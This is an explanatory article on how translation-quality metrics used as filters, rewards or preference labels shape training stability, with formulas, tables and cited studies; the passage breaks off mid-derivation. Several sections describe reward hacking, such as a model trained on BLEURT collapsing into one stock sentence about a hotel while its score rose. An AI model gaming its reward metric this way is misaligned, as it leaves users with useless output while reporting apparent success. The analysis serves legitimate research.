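# How the choice of quality metric affects training stability in machine translation

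## How does a quality metric come to decide what a translation model learns?

Machine translation systems are neural networks that learn from example translations, and developers increasingly judge which examples are good with a quality metric, a program that gives a translation a score meant to predict how people would judge it. Ramos, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) warn in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* that a metric not closely aligned with human judgement can select "poorly correlated and misaligned sentences" for training, and that these can make training more unstable. Misaligned sentences are pairs in which the source and its supposed translation do not say the same thing, whereas a metric is aligned with human judgement when it agrees with people.

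The warning concerns filtering training data. Training also uses metrics as rewards and to pick the better of two translations. The training procedure takes different information from the metric in each case, so the metric's mistakes do different kinds of damage.

### Training without a metric

In ordinary training a developer collects source sentences $x$ with human translations $y$, which the field calls references, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until the references become probable. The loss for one pair is

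$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $L$ is the length of the reference in words, $y_t$ is its $t$-th word, $y_{<t}$ stands for the words before that one, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model assigns. The loss is small when every word of the reference is probable given the source and the preceding words; hence the name maximum-likelihood training.

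This formula does not measure whether $y$ is a good translation of $x$. A misaligned pair changes the parameters just as any other pair does, and often by more, because a competent model assigns low probability to the words in $y$, which makes the loss large.

*Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2015) repeats two further criticisms from earlier work. The first is that the model continues from a human's words during training but from its own, including its mistakes, in use. The second is that the loss works word by word, while people judge the whole sentence. Both are reasons to use a metric in training, since a metric can score a complete sentence that the model has produced.

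### What the metrics compare

Lexical metrics count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. BLEU counts matching words and short word sequences, and chrF does the same with characters. For example, suppose two systems translate the German sentence *Der Arzt riet ihr, das Medikament nicht abzusetzen*, and the reference is "The doctor advised her not to stop taking the medicine". The first system outputs "The doctor advised her to stop taking the medicine", and the second outputs "The physician told her to stay on the medication". Every word of the first translation appears in the reference, in the same order. The second shares only four of its nine words with the reference, and no two neighbouring words. BLEU and chrF therefore score the first translation higher, although any human judge would prefer the second because the first gives the patient the opposite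 advice.

Neural metrics rely on a language model, which turns sentences into vectors that reflect their meaning. Most add a component that predicts a score from those vectors and is trained on human ratings of earlier translations. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) sorts several neural metrics by their inputs. BLEURT compares the translation with the reference, and COMET also uses the source. The paper also lists BERTScore and BARTScore, which use a language model but no human ratings. BERTScore matches word vectors, and BARTScore uses the probability that a text-generating model assigns to a sentence. A neural metric may treat "stay on" and "not stop taking" as equivalent, and neural metrics generally agree with people better than lexical ones do.

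Both kinds depend on the reference, which can itself be poor. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Xu, Sharaf and colleagues, 2024) includes a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council. The human reference in English gives the council's name only as "CEP", while two translation models, GPT-4 and the smaller ALMA, spelled it out. A metric that rewards closeness to that reference gives their translations lower scores for being more informative.

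Quality estimation (QE) metrics need no reference translation. COMET-QE and CometKiwi score a translation from the source alone, and MetricX-24 works with or without a reference. This makes them the natural tool for filtering sentence pairs, because a reference-based metric would have to compare the human translation with itself. It also lets developers train on text that nobody has translated. The drawback is that there is no reference to check the score against. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) gives an example of an English-to-Chinese task where the output was in Korean. MetricX gave it −2.36 on a scale from −25 to a perfect 0.

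### Selecting what to imitate

The simplest way to use a metric leaves the maximum-likelihood loss as it is and changes the data. Ramos and colleagues scored each sentence pair with COMET-QE, ranked the pairs and kept the best-scoring part. If $D$ is the full collection, $m$ the metric and $\tau$ a threshold, the model trains on

$$D_\tau = \{(x,y)\in D : m(x,y)\geq \tau\}.$$

The training procedure receives only a yes or a no for each pair, so a pair that barely cleared the threshold counts as much as the best one in the collection. The metric can therefore rank the kept pairs badly without doing harm. Its errors matter only when they let in a misaligned pair or keep out a sound one.

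A metric can also select training examples from a model's own outputs. To train one comparison model, Liu and colleagues sampled 32 translations of each source sentence as a candidate pool, then trained with the usual loss on the translation the metric scored highest, in place of a reference. A translation can score highest because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and a larger pool gives more chances for an overrated translation to come first.

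In both versions, selection happens before training starts. Any mistakes the metric made are already in the data, and changes in the model during training cannot cause new ones.

### The score as reward

That protection goes once the metric scores the model's outputs while it trains. Shen and colleagues brought one form of this, minimum risk training (MRT), to neural translation. "Risk" means the loss that the metric assigns to the model's translations on average:

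$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\sum_{s=1}^{S}\;\sum_{y\in\mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})}P(y\mid x^{(s)};\theta)\,\Delta(y,y^{(s)})$$

Here $S$ is the number of training pairs, $x^{(s)}$ and $y^{(s)}$ are the $s$-th source and its reference, $\mathcal{Y}(x^{(s)})$ is the set of all possible translations of that source, $P$ is the probability the model assigns to translation $y$, and $\Delta$ is the metric's loss, such as negative BLEU. Nobody can enumerate all possible translations, so Shen and colleagues sampled up to 100 candidates, added the reference, and rescaled the probabilities over that set. The metric can be any program that returns a number, because the calculation never differentiates $\Delta$.

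Their toy example shows how this works. Three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5, so the first is best and the second worst. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83, so training moves the model that way. If the metric confused the best candidate with the worst, their losses would be swapped. The risk would then be −0.71 with the first set of probabilities and −0.41 with the second, and the same procedure, working as designed, would move the model towards the worst translation.

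Work on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, usually writes the goal as an expected reward to maximise:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[R(x,y)\right]$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta$ is again the translation model, treated as a distribution over translations $y$ of the source $x$; $R$ is the reward, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's outputs. If the reward is the negative of the metric's loss, this is the MRT objective for one sentence. Methods differ in how the developer estimates the update from a handful of samples. Ramos and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far a single update can move the model.

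Many recent translation projects use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepSeekMath* for mathematical reasoning. The model produces a group of $G$ translations of one source, eight in the work of Liu and colleagues, and the metric gives them rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each translation then receives an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\varepsilon}$$

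The numerator is a translation's reward minus the average reward of its group. The denominator is the group's standard deviation, which measures how far the rewards spread, plus a small constant $\varepsilon$ that some implementations add to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. Training raises the probability of translations with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. A penalty usually discourages the model from drifting far from where it started.

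If a metric overrates every translation of a sentence by the same amount, subtracting the mean removes the error. Only the differences between translations of the same source remain, and the division can magnify them. Rewards of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 give advantages of about −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Rewards of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702 give −1.09, 0 and 1.09, even with the $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 that *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT* (Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa, 2026) uses. A difference of a thousandth, which could easily be metric noise, therefore changes the model nearly as much as a difference of a tenth.

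The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same bias towards groups whose rewards vary little. Exactly equal rewards are harmless by comparison, because they make every advantage zero. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that only the penalty against drifting then acts on the model.

In all these methods, the metric scores each new output, so its error affects every training step. The outputs also change as the model does, so the metric can end up scoring sentences quite unlike those for which it had human ratings.

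Some recent rewards still include lexical metrics. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, uses a final reward that is half MetricX and half chrF++, a variant of chrF that also counts words. *CAT-Translate* (2026), which trains compact Japanese–English models, combines MetricX-24 with BLEU in the hope that one component makes up for the weaknesses of another.

### Labelling the better and the worse translation

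A metric can also act as a judge between candidates. Xu and colleagues gathered three translations of each source sentence: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA, the model they wanted to improve. Two large QE metrics scored all three. The translation with the highest average became the chosen one, the lowest became the rejected one, and the researchers threw the middle one away. They then trained with contrastive preference optimisation (CPO), whose loss is

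$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen translation and $y_l$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the gap between the two translations counts. The averages run over the labelled pairs. The part with $\sigma$ falls as the chosen translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. The part after it is a likelihood loss on the chosen translation, which keeps the model from widening the gap merely by making both translations improbable.

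CPO uses the metric's scores only to rank the two translations, so a pair with a small score difference enters the loss in the same form as a pair with a large one. The main risk is therefore a mislabelled preference pair, in which the metric ranks two translations in the opposite order to human judges. With such a pair, CPO raises the probability of the worse translation and lowers that of the better one relative to it. Training the model to imitate the worse translation would also give it a bad example, but would not teach it to avoid the better one.

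Many of the comparisons are close by design. Xu and colleagues want the model to learn the last refinements, so even the translations they reject may be of high quality. This is reasonable if the metric can tell very good translations from good ones, which is harder than telling sound sentence pairs from misaligned ones.

The metric's influence also depends on the candidate pool. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* that if the pool contains the human reference and the metric is chrF, the reference always wins because it matches itself perfectly. The metric then determines only which of the other translations is rejected. They also built pools from 50 samples of the model being trained, which excludes both the reference and translations from outside systems.

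### What papers mean by instability

The word covers several different events, and a result about one of them need not carry over to another.

| Term | What happens | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | The output becomes useless while the trained metric stays high | Read samples, count repeated outputs, and apply metrics that played no part in training |
| Metric divergence | The trained metric rises while other metrics fall | Compare the change in each metric with the base model, that is, the model before metric-guided training |
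| Peak followed by decline | Quality improves, then worsens as training continues | Score held-out text at regular intervals and compare the best point with the last |
| Run-to-run variance | Runs that differ only in random seed end differently | Repeat the whole run with several seeds and take the spread of the final scores |
| Noisy gradients | Updates computed from different samples point in different directions | Freeze the model, recompute the update from fresh samples, and measure the spread |

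Yan and colleagues report a clear case of collapse. After they trained an English–German model on BLEURT, it translated 689 of 3,003 test sentences as the same clumsy praise of a hotel. BLEURT had risen by 15 per cent and BLEU had fallen to zero. When they trained on COMET instead, COMET rose by 13 per cent and BLEU fell by 15 per cent, while the related neural metric UniTE also rose. In this case the metrics diverged without a collapse, and translation quality may not have fallen. Yan and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to use different words from the reference translation. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues use "instability" for this kind of disagreement, chiefly between neural and lexical metrics.

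Researchers can see a score peak and then decline only if they evaluate the model during training. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues gained 3.01 points of chrF++ for translation into Tibetan with about 3,000 training steps. When they used a 10,000-step schedule and different training text, the score fell from the base model's level of about 23 to below 2 unless they stopped early. The longer run would have looked like a failure or a success depending on whether they reported only the final model or only the best checkpoint.

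Run-to-run variance takes the most compute of the five to measure, because each data point requires a complete training run. The significance tests that papers commonly report are not a substitute for measuring it. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues use paired bootstrap resampling, which redraws the test sentences many times to check whether a difference between two trained models could be due to chance in the selection of test sentences. It does not show what a second training run would have produced.

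Gradients are noisy even with a flawless metric, because every method here estimates an average from a few samples. The noise can cancel out over thousands of steps, so training can still produce a good model. But if a metric consistently overrates one kind of bad sentence, the updates may point in similar directions and lead every run to the same collapse, with little variance between seeds.

Ramos and colleagues name gradient variance as one of the difficulties of reinforcement learning and choose PPO to control it. However, their evidence that training on filtered data is more stable is "the overall increase in performance". Filtering could have improved the final scores by making the updates less noisy, but the cleaner pairs could also have taught the model to translate better without reducing that noise.

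## How closely do metrics agree with human judges?

Researchers measure a metric's agreement with human judges by collecting human scores for a set of translations and comparing them with the metric's scores. The measured agreement depends a good deal on how the judges gave their scores, which statistic the researchers compute and, most of all, which translations they compare.

### How people score translations

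Much of the human rating data comes from WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and metrics. In direct assessment (DA), an annotator reads a translation and scores it from 0 to 100. This is simple, but the score does not show what the annotator objected to.

Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the annotator instead marks each error and labels its type and severity. The score starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. WMT26 (2026) counts awkward phrasing as minor and incorrect information as major. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* that the method is very expensive because it needs trained linguists.

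In error span annotation (ESA), annotators mark errors and their severity without naming the type, then choose an overall score from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) used ESA scores for 14 language pairs and Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) scores for two. In 2026 WMT moved to contrastive ESA, in which an annotator evaluates several translations of a text at once. This is closer to the comparison needed for training, but *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) warns that the new scores may not match those from ordinary ESA.

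Human evaluation methods do not always agree. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found that metrics trained on DA scores, including COMET and BLEURT, did not give top scores to translations in which MQM annotators had found no errors. They suspect the cause is low agreement between DA and MQM.

Annotators who follow the same method also differ. Garland and Berger had two sets of ESA annotations for some of their data. They counted a translation in that data as error-free if its average score was at least 85 and at least one of the two annotators had marked no error, even if the other had marked one.

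Disagreement of this kind limits how well any metric can do. Suppose the scores of two equally reliable annotators have a correlation of 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and that their errors are independent. A flawless metric would then correlate at only $\sqrt{0.5}\approx 0.71$ with either annotator, which is still higher than their correlation with each other. Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report in *CompactQE* that small open language models exceeded the agreement between human annotators at ranking systems, but this does not show that the models judge better than a careful person. At WMT25 most translations in the human evaluation received two ESA judgements, but the second set arrived too late for the full analysis, so the main figures measure agreement with the first set alone.

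### Three measures and five translations

Imagine five translations of one sentence, with a human score and a metric score for each on the same scale.

| Translation | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 85 |
| B | 90 | 88 |
| C | 90 | 87 |
| D | 85 | 82 |
| E | 40 | 48 |

Pearson correlation measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)(m_i-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i-\bar h)^2\,\sum_i (m_i-\bar m)^2}}$$

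Here $h_i$ and $m_i$ are the human and metric scores of translation $i$, and $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are their averages, 80 and 78. The numerator is 1,515 and the denominator about 1,533, so $r$ is 0.99. But translation E alone contributes 1,200 to the numerator, so the correlation is high mostly because the metric and the human judges both gave E a low score.

Kendall's tau ignores the size of the differences and looks at the order within each pair of translations. In the version that allows for ties,

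$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_h)(C+D+T_m)}}$$

where $C$ is the number of pairs that the metric and the human put in the same order, $D$ the number they put in opposite orders, $T_h$ the number tied only in the human scores and $T_m$ the number tied only in the metric's. Five translations make ten pairs. The metric gets seven right and two wrong, because it places both B and C above A, and the human scores tie B with C. Tau is therefore $5/\sqrt{10\times 9}$, or 0.53.

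Pairwise accuracy with ties is the share of all pairs on which the two agree, and it counts a tie as a verdict like any other:

$$\mathrm{acc}=\frac{C+T_{hm}}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

$T_{hm}$ is the number of pairs tied in both sets of scores. Most metrics produce decimals that are almost never exactly equal, so they would get nearly every human tie wrong. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating metric scores within a threshold of each other as equal, with the threshold chosen to maximize the metric's accuracy. Without calibration, the accuracy here is 7 out of 10. A threshold of 1 point makes B and C a tie and raises the accuracy to 8 out of 10. A threshold of 3 would be too large, because it would also tie A and D, which the metric had ordered correctly.

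Removing E leaves four good translations and changes the picture.

| Measure | All five | Without E |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration | 0.80 | 0.67 |

A to D have the same scores in both columns. The metric separates a bad translation from good ones but ranks the best one third. How much that matters depends on what a developer wants to use the metric for.

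### From whole systems to single sentences

The highest reported agreement is usually at the system level, where a metric ranks whole translation systems by their average scores. Averaging hides much of the error in individual scores. Suppose one system's translations are always 2 points better than another's, and the metric's score for each translation is off by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the metric compares one translation from each system, it scores the better one higher about 56 per cent of the time, which is little better than chance. If it compares averages over 1,000 sentences, it almost never ranks the systems wrongly. Using a metric to choose between two translations for a training example relies on their individual scores, without any averaging.

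Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues measured how much agreement between metrics and human judges remains as the task becomes more like the one in training. They used English–German translations from WMT23 with MQM scores, and calculated Spearman correlation, which is Pearson correlation applied to ranks. They first pooled all the translations, then compared only translations of the same source, and finally kept only sources whose translations all lacked major errors. All three samples were the same size.

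| Metric | All translations pooled | Same source | Same source, no major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| chrF | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| COMET | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| CometKiwi | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.37 |

MetricX-23 loses more than half its correlation between the first column and the last, and COMET loses about two thirds. The researchers suggest that the loss within a source comes from how developers train metrics. A metric usually learns to predict a score for one translation at a time, which doesn't require it to distinguish between translations of the same sentence.

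The correlation falls further among good translations partly because their range of quality is narrower, as in the example above. Many of them also have identical human scores, so there is no human ranking for a metric to match. The last column is therefore only weak evidence that metrics make larger errors on good translations, but it is strong evidence that their errors are large compared with the remaining differences in quality. A developer refining a good model has only those differences to learn from. In the WMT data from 2022 and 2023 that the researchers examined, at least 52.6 per cent of translations in every set had no major error.

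GEMBA-MQM, which prompts GPT-4 to list MQM errors, did best in the last column and was also the best at recognising error-free translations. However, it often found no errors in GPT-4's own translations where people had found some. That would be a weakness in judging a candidate pool that includes GPT-4's translations, as Xu and colleagues' did.

Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, collected human scores specifically for this kind of choice. They used five strong systems to translate 200 source texts for each of two language pairs. One linguist per language pair read all five translations of a source together and scored them from 0 to 100, with equal scores allowed. Kendall's tau between the metrics' scores and the linguists' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.34. The translation a metric scored highest also had the linguist's highest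 score, alone or tied, between 38 and 51 per cent of the time.

Ties for first place made it easier to pick a top system from the five candidates by chance. Based on the study's counts of how often each system came top, a random pick would have succeeded about 26 per cent of the time for English–German and about 39 per cent for Chinese–English. The metrics were therefore clearly useful for English–German. For Chinese–English, they agreed with the linguist only 41 to 49 per cent of the time, while always choosing Google Translate's version would have matched the linguist more than half the time. Only one person judged each language pair, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

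### Agreement without comparing meanings

A metric can also agree with people for reasons that have little to do with judging translations. Researchers test for this with sentinel metrics, which they train on human scores while withholding information needed to judge a translation. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) describes three from WMT24. One received only the translation, one only the source, and one only the reference.

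A source-only sentinel gives every translation of a sentence the same score, so it cannot rank them by quality. It can still learn which sentences are hard to translate and tend to get low scores, which raises its agreement with human judges when researchers pool translations of different sentences. In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, the sentinel ranked 25th under three ways of computing segment-level agreement but 13th under a fourth, which presumably compares translations across sources. The same effect may explain some of the drop that Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found when they stopped pooling.

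When a metric's scores partly reflect how hard the source is, GRPO cancels out that effect by subtracting the group's average reward, because all translations in a group share the same source. Filtering compares pairs with different sources, so such a metric could discard good translations of hard sentences and keep mediocre translations of easy ones.

Comparing only translations of the same source does not reveal the weakness of the translation-only sentinel, which can score fluent text above clumsy text without using the source. It ranked between 6th and 16th under the same four measures. Some agreement with human judges is expected because fluent translations tend to be better, but training a model on such a score would not reward it for preserving the source's meaning.

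### The WMT25 results

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 metrics and language-model judges. They measured system-level agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which checks whether the metric's scores and the human scores support the same conclusion about each pair of systems, with the same degree of statistical confidence. They measured segment-level agreement with pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, comparing only translations of the same source. The averages below cover the 14 language pairs with human references.

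| Metric | Type | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | Lexical | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| chrF | Lexical | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| COMET-22 | Neural, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi-22 | Neural, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | Neural | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language-model judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | Language-model judge | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| TASER-Ref | Reasoning-model judge, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
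| Translation-only sentinel | Sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| Source-only sentinel | Sentinel | 0.509 | 0.193 |

The source-only sentinel ties every pair, so its segment-level accuracy of 0.193 must be the share of pairs that people tied. Random guessing that never predicted a tie would be right on half of the remaining pairs, for an accuracy of about 0.40. The best segment-level accuracy is 0.558, about 0.16 above chance, and belongs to YiSi-1, a metric that compares the translation's word vectors with those of the reference. The translation-only sentinel is 0.09 above chance, and it beat CometKiwi-22, which also receives the source, at both levels.

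GPT-4.1 ranked systems better than any other entrant, but on single translations it did slightly worse than the translation-only sentinel, and Claude 4 did worse than a coin toss. Claude 4 was excellent at ranking systems, so it more likely gave many translations the same score than ordered them backwards. Tie calibration, which can merge scores that differ slightly, cannot separate equal ones. TASER-Ref, which uses OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and a reference, did well at both levels, so not every language-model judge has this weakness.

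More surprisingly, BLEU and chrF beat COMET-22 and MetricX-25 at both levels, although trained neural metrics had been stronger in recent years. Lavie and colleagues point to changes in the test, which used sources chosen for their difficulty, fewer and longer segments, and more varied languages and translation quality. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with an ordinary count of correctly ordered systems made almost no difference, so the choice of system-level statistic does not explain the result. The selection of texts may also have favoured chrF, because the organisers limited human evaluation to the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most by chrF.

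The WMT25 results are weak evidence for training on chrF, because the segment-level margins are small and chrF had professional human references, which QE metrics don't use. But the results do suggest that a metric's level of agreement with human judges isn't a fixed value that a developer can look up before training.

The WMT26 test set covers 21 language pairs and replaces references translated from scratch with edited machine translations or synthetic references. WMT26 also adds a task of classifying segments as error-free or not, which resembles a filter's yes-or-no decision. Machine Translate's *WMT26* programme lists a findings paper subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which is consistent with Guttmann and colleagues' claim about small models.

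### Unfamiliar text, languages and systems

A learned metric is trained on human ratings of particular texts in particular languages, and its agreement with people can fall on other texts or languages. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues cite 2024 work by Zouhar and colleagues showing that learned metrics can be sensitive to domain, meaning the kind of text. The texts used for training and testing can differ widely. COMET-22's developers trained it on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019 and one further collection, and WMT25 then tested it on passages that included short stories, video transcripts and social media posts. Lexical metrics are not trained on ratings, which fits their good results in 2025, but the test changed in too many ways at once to show that domain was the cause.

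Metrics have more difficulty with languages that have little translated text. Lavie and colleagues report poor correlation with human judgement in these languages on test sets designed to expose metrics' weaknesses. They also give separate averages for English–Italian and English–Maasai combined, two pairs for which metrics had no references. On these pairs, MetricX-25 scored 0.583 at ranking systems, while a sentinel metric that sees only the translation scored 0.593. Access to the source gave MetricX-25 no visible advantage at the system level across the two pairs, though the average cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from Maasai.

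For some languages, nobody can check a metric's agreement with human judges before using it. Garland and Berger needed development data for translation from English into Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks. They took 2,000 segments, treated half as error-free and corrupted the other half with punctuation errors, missing or added words and stray source text. They concede that the result is nowhere near equivalent to real data. A metric that detects a random extra word may still miss a fluent mistranslation, which a capable model is more likely to produce.

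Agreement also depends on which systems produced the translations. Some systems at WMT25 were tuned to score well on metrics, and Lavie and colleagues recalculated the system-level agreement figures for a selection of systems to examine the effect. COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 and MetricX-25 from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF barely changed, from 0.789 to 0.786. The trained metrics thus seem to have agreed less well with people when systems tuned to metrics were included. Metric-guided training also tunes a model in this way.

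## How does a metric's error become wrong examples and unstable updates?

A correlation lumps together everything that separates a metric from human judges. For training it helps to split the difference in two. For a source $x$ and a translation $y$, write the metric's score as

$$m(x,y)=q(x,y)+b(x,y)+e$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is systematic error, which depends on features of the output, and $e$ is random error, which averages zero and has no connection with anything the translation model could learn to produce. A metric that overrates long sentences, or one stock sentence about a hotel, has systematic error. A metric that scores one sound translation slightly too high and the next slightly too low, for no reason that recurs, has random error.

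Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the same distinction in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifiers, programs that mark a language model's answers right or wrong during training. They conclude that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors usually just delay learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may halt it or ruin the model. Most of these studies concern mathematics and code, so they are only indirect evidence about translation, though many use GRPO.

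Most metrics are deterministic, so scoring the same translation again gives the same error. The error is random only in that it varies unpredictably from one translation to another.

### How often random error reverses a pair

Leave out systematic error for now. Assume that the human and metric scores of the candidate translations are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and rescale both to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The human score is then

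$$h = r\,m+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,z$$

where $z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $m$.

Draw two candidates at random. Let $U$ be the difference between their metric scores and $V$ the difference between their human scores, each divided by its standard deviation. The same relation holds, $V=rU+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, with $U$ and $Z$ independent standard normals, so the point $(U,Z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The metric prefers the first candidate when the point lies on the positive side of the direction $(1,0)$. Human judges prefer it when the point lies on the positive side of $(r,\sqrt{1-r^2})$. The angle between the two directions is $\arccos r$, and the metric and the judges disagree in two wedges of that angle, out of a full circle of $2\pi$:

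$$P(\text{wrong order})=\frac{2\arccos r}{2\pi}=\frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

The share of random pairs put in the wrong order is 40 per cent at a correlation of $r=0.3$, 33 per cent at 0.5 and 14 per cent at 0.9. Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues found correlations of 0.27 to 0.46 across translations of the same source, which would put a third or more of random pairs in the wrong order.

A developer who knows the size of the metric's preference can say more. If the two metric scores differ by $d$ standard deviations, the human scores differ by $rd+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,(z_1-z_2)$. The term $z_1-z_2$ has a variance of 2, so

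$$P(\text{wrong order}\mid d)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-rd}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. At $r=0.5$ the metric is wrong 42 per cent of the time when $d$ is 0.5, and 3 per cent of the time when $d$ is 4.5. The second gap sounds extreme, but it is about the average distance between the best and the worst of 50 normally distributed scores. With three candidates the average distance is 1.7, where the metric would be wrong 24 per cent of the time. The formula holds even though the metric itself picked out the two extremes, because the choice depends only on $m$ and leaves $z$ alone. So a larger pool gives cleaner labels, as long as there really is no systematic error.

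Human translation scores are not normally distributed. In the WMT data above, more than half the translations had no major error, and many had identical scores, so many pairs have no correct order. The formulas therefore describe how mislabelling changes with $r$ and $d$ better than they predict its rate.

### Why similar candidates are harder

The correlation $r$ belongs to a metric and a set of candidates together. If random error is independent of quality, and the two have variances $\sigma_e^2$ and $\sigma_q^2$, then

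$$r=\frac{\sigma_q}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

When quality and error both have a variance of 1, $r$ is 0.71 and the metric reverses 25 per cent of random pairs. If quality has a variance of only 0.04 among the candidates for one source and the error variance stays at 1, $r$ drops to 0.20 and the metric reverses 44 per cent of pairs. It reverses more pairs because the candidates differ less in quality.

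The same thing happens with whole systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) cites correlations as high as 0.9 between leading metrics and human judgments over a large set of translation systems, but sometimes negative correlations among the four best. With only four systems, some of the negative values could be due to chance. The paper also cites a 2019 finding by Fomicheva and Specia that, on single sentences, metrics distinguish between good translations better than between bad ones. If that holds, $\sigma_e$ is smaller for good translations, and agreement falls less than the formula suggests.

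GRPO gives metric error more influence when a group's translations are nearly identical, because it divides each reward by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. For example, quality and error might both have a standard deviation of 1 in a varied group, but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.1 in a group of near-identical translations. If GRPO only subtracted the mean, the rewards would have standard deviations of 1.41 and 0.10, so the near-identical group would have about a fourteenth of the varied group's influence. Division gives both groups equal influence, although 96 per cent of the variance in the near-identical group's rewards is error.

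*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a study of recommender systems, shows that without the small constant $\varepsilon$, the squared advantages in a group of $G$ outputs add up to $G-1$ whenever the rewards differ at all. If seven of eight translations tie and the eighth scores slightly higher, it gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35. A single correct answer among seven wrong ones would get the same advantage. When the reward differences are no larger than the noise, the update is still full-sized, and noise determines its direction.

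The updates also scatter more. For a prompt $x$ and $K$ sampled outputs, *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the variance of the GRPO gradient that is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2(x)}{\mathrm{RV}(x)}$$

where $\sigma^2(x)$ is a noise term and $\mathrm{RV}(x)$ is the variance of the reward. If the noise stays the same and the reward variance falls to a quarter, the developer needs four times as many samples to keep the bound where it was.

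Leaving out the division can slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward varies little over the initial model's outputs, ordinary policy-gradient training improves true quality slowly, and that a more accurate reward need not vary more. Keeping the division counters this slowness but magnifies noise in the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared training with and without the division on open-ended writing, using a learned reward. The trained model's win rate on one benchmark was 48.7 per cent with the division and 52.6 per cent without it. On mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards, the division made little difference, as one would expect if the harm comes from magnified noise. Neural translation metrics are closer to the writing reward, because their scores are finely graded and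 imperfect.

### What more data removes

The simplest case in which random errors cancel is REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, which weights each output's gradient by its reward. For one source, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[m\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[q]+\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[b]$$

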